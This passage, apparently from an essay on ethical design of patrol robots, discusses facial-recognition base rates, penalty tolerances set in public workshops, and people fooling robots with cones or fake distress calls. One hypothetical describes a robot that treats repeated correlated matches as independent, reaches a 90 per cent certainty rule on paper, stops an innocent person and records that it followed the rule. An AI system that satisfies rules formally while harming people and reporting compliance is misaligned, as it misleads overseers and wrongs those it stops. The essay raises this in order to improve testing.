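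The study is relevant to patrols because people may be less inclined to obstruct a patrol robot if they see kicking it as a real vice. It does not address whether a robot's own conduct is right. A test of public attitudes to such robots could usefully cover both how people treat the robots and how the robots treat people.

### Robots among the public

*Creating Trustworthy Patrol Robot with an Ethical Design Approach* (2024) describes a patrol robot cheap enough for developing countries to mass-produce. The project uses an Arduino microcontroller and facial recognition to identify criminals, and its design takes ethical risks and standards into account. A robot that relies on facial recognition can satisfy a formal rule and still stop innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one passer-by in 1,000 is on a wanted list, and that the software matches 99 per cent of the people on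 the list and 1 per cent of everyone else. After one match, the robot's belief that the person is wanted should be only 9 per cent. If it takes a second picture and treats another match as independent evidence, its belief rises to 91 per cent. But an innocent person who looks like a suspect in one picture will probably look like the suspect in the next, so the true probability may still be close to 9 per cent. A robot required to be 90 per cent certain before stopping someone would stop this person and record that it had followed the rule.

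Robots with small hardware can still use the planning methods in ethically compliant systems. A basic microcontroller has far too little memory to search through thousands of simulated futures, but designers can compute a policy on an ordinary computer and load only the result. The two-node controller for the bench needs one bit of memory to track its current node. Measuring the sensor's error rates at night, in the rain and on different groups of people is the expensive part, and a cheap robot needs those measurements just as much as a costly one.

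People also have to set the penalties. *Responsible Service Robots*, a study of robots in cities, combined an analysis of the ethical and legal literature with three workshops in October 2024, the first of them on what citizens need from a smart city. Participants in such a workshop are unlikely to propose a numerical tolerance such as 0.5, but the organisers of one about patrol robots could ask how many woken sleepers would be as bad as one abandoned person. If the answer were five, the robot should approach when its belief exceeds 1/6, as in the bench example. If the answer were above about 40, the robot should approach everyone after a single reading. Telling participants this would let them compare what they think is right with what the planner will do, and they might want to reconsider their answer.

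The same study cites a 2023 protest in San Francisco, in which people disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on them. Simulated bystanders rarely interfere with robots in this way. If a patrol robot stops for every distress report, a group of students can keep it at one bench all night by groaning, while someone who is really ill waits on the next bench. A sensor test with cooperative actors would not reveal this problem, so testers should also pay a few people to try to fool the robot.
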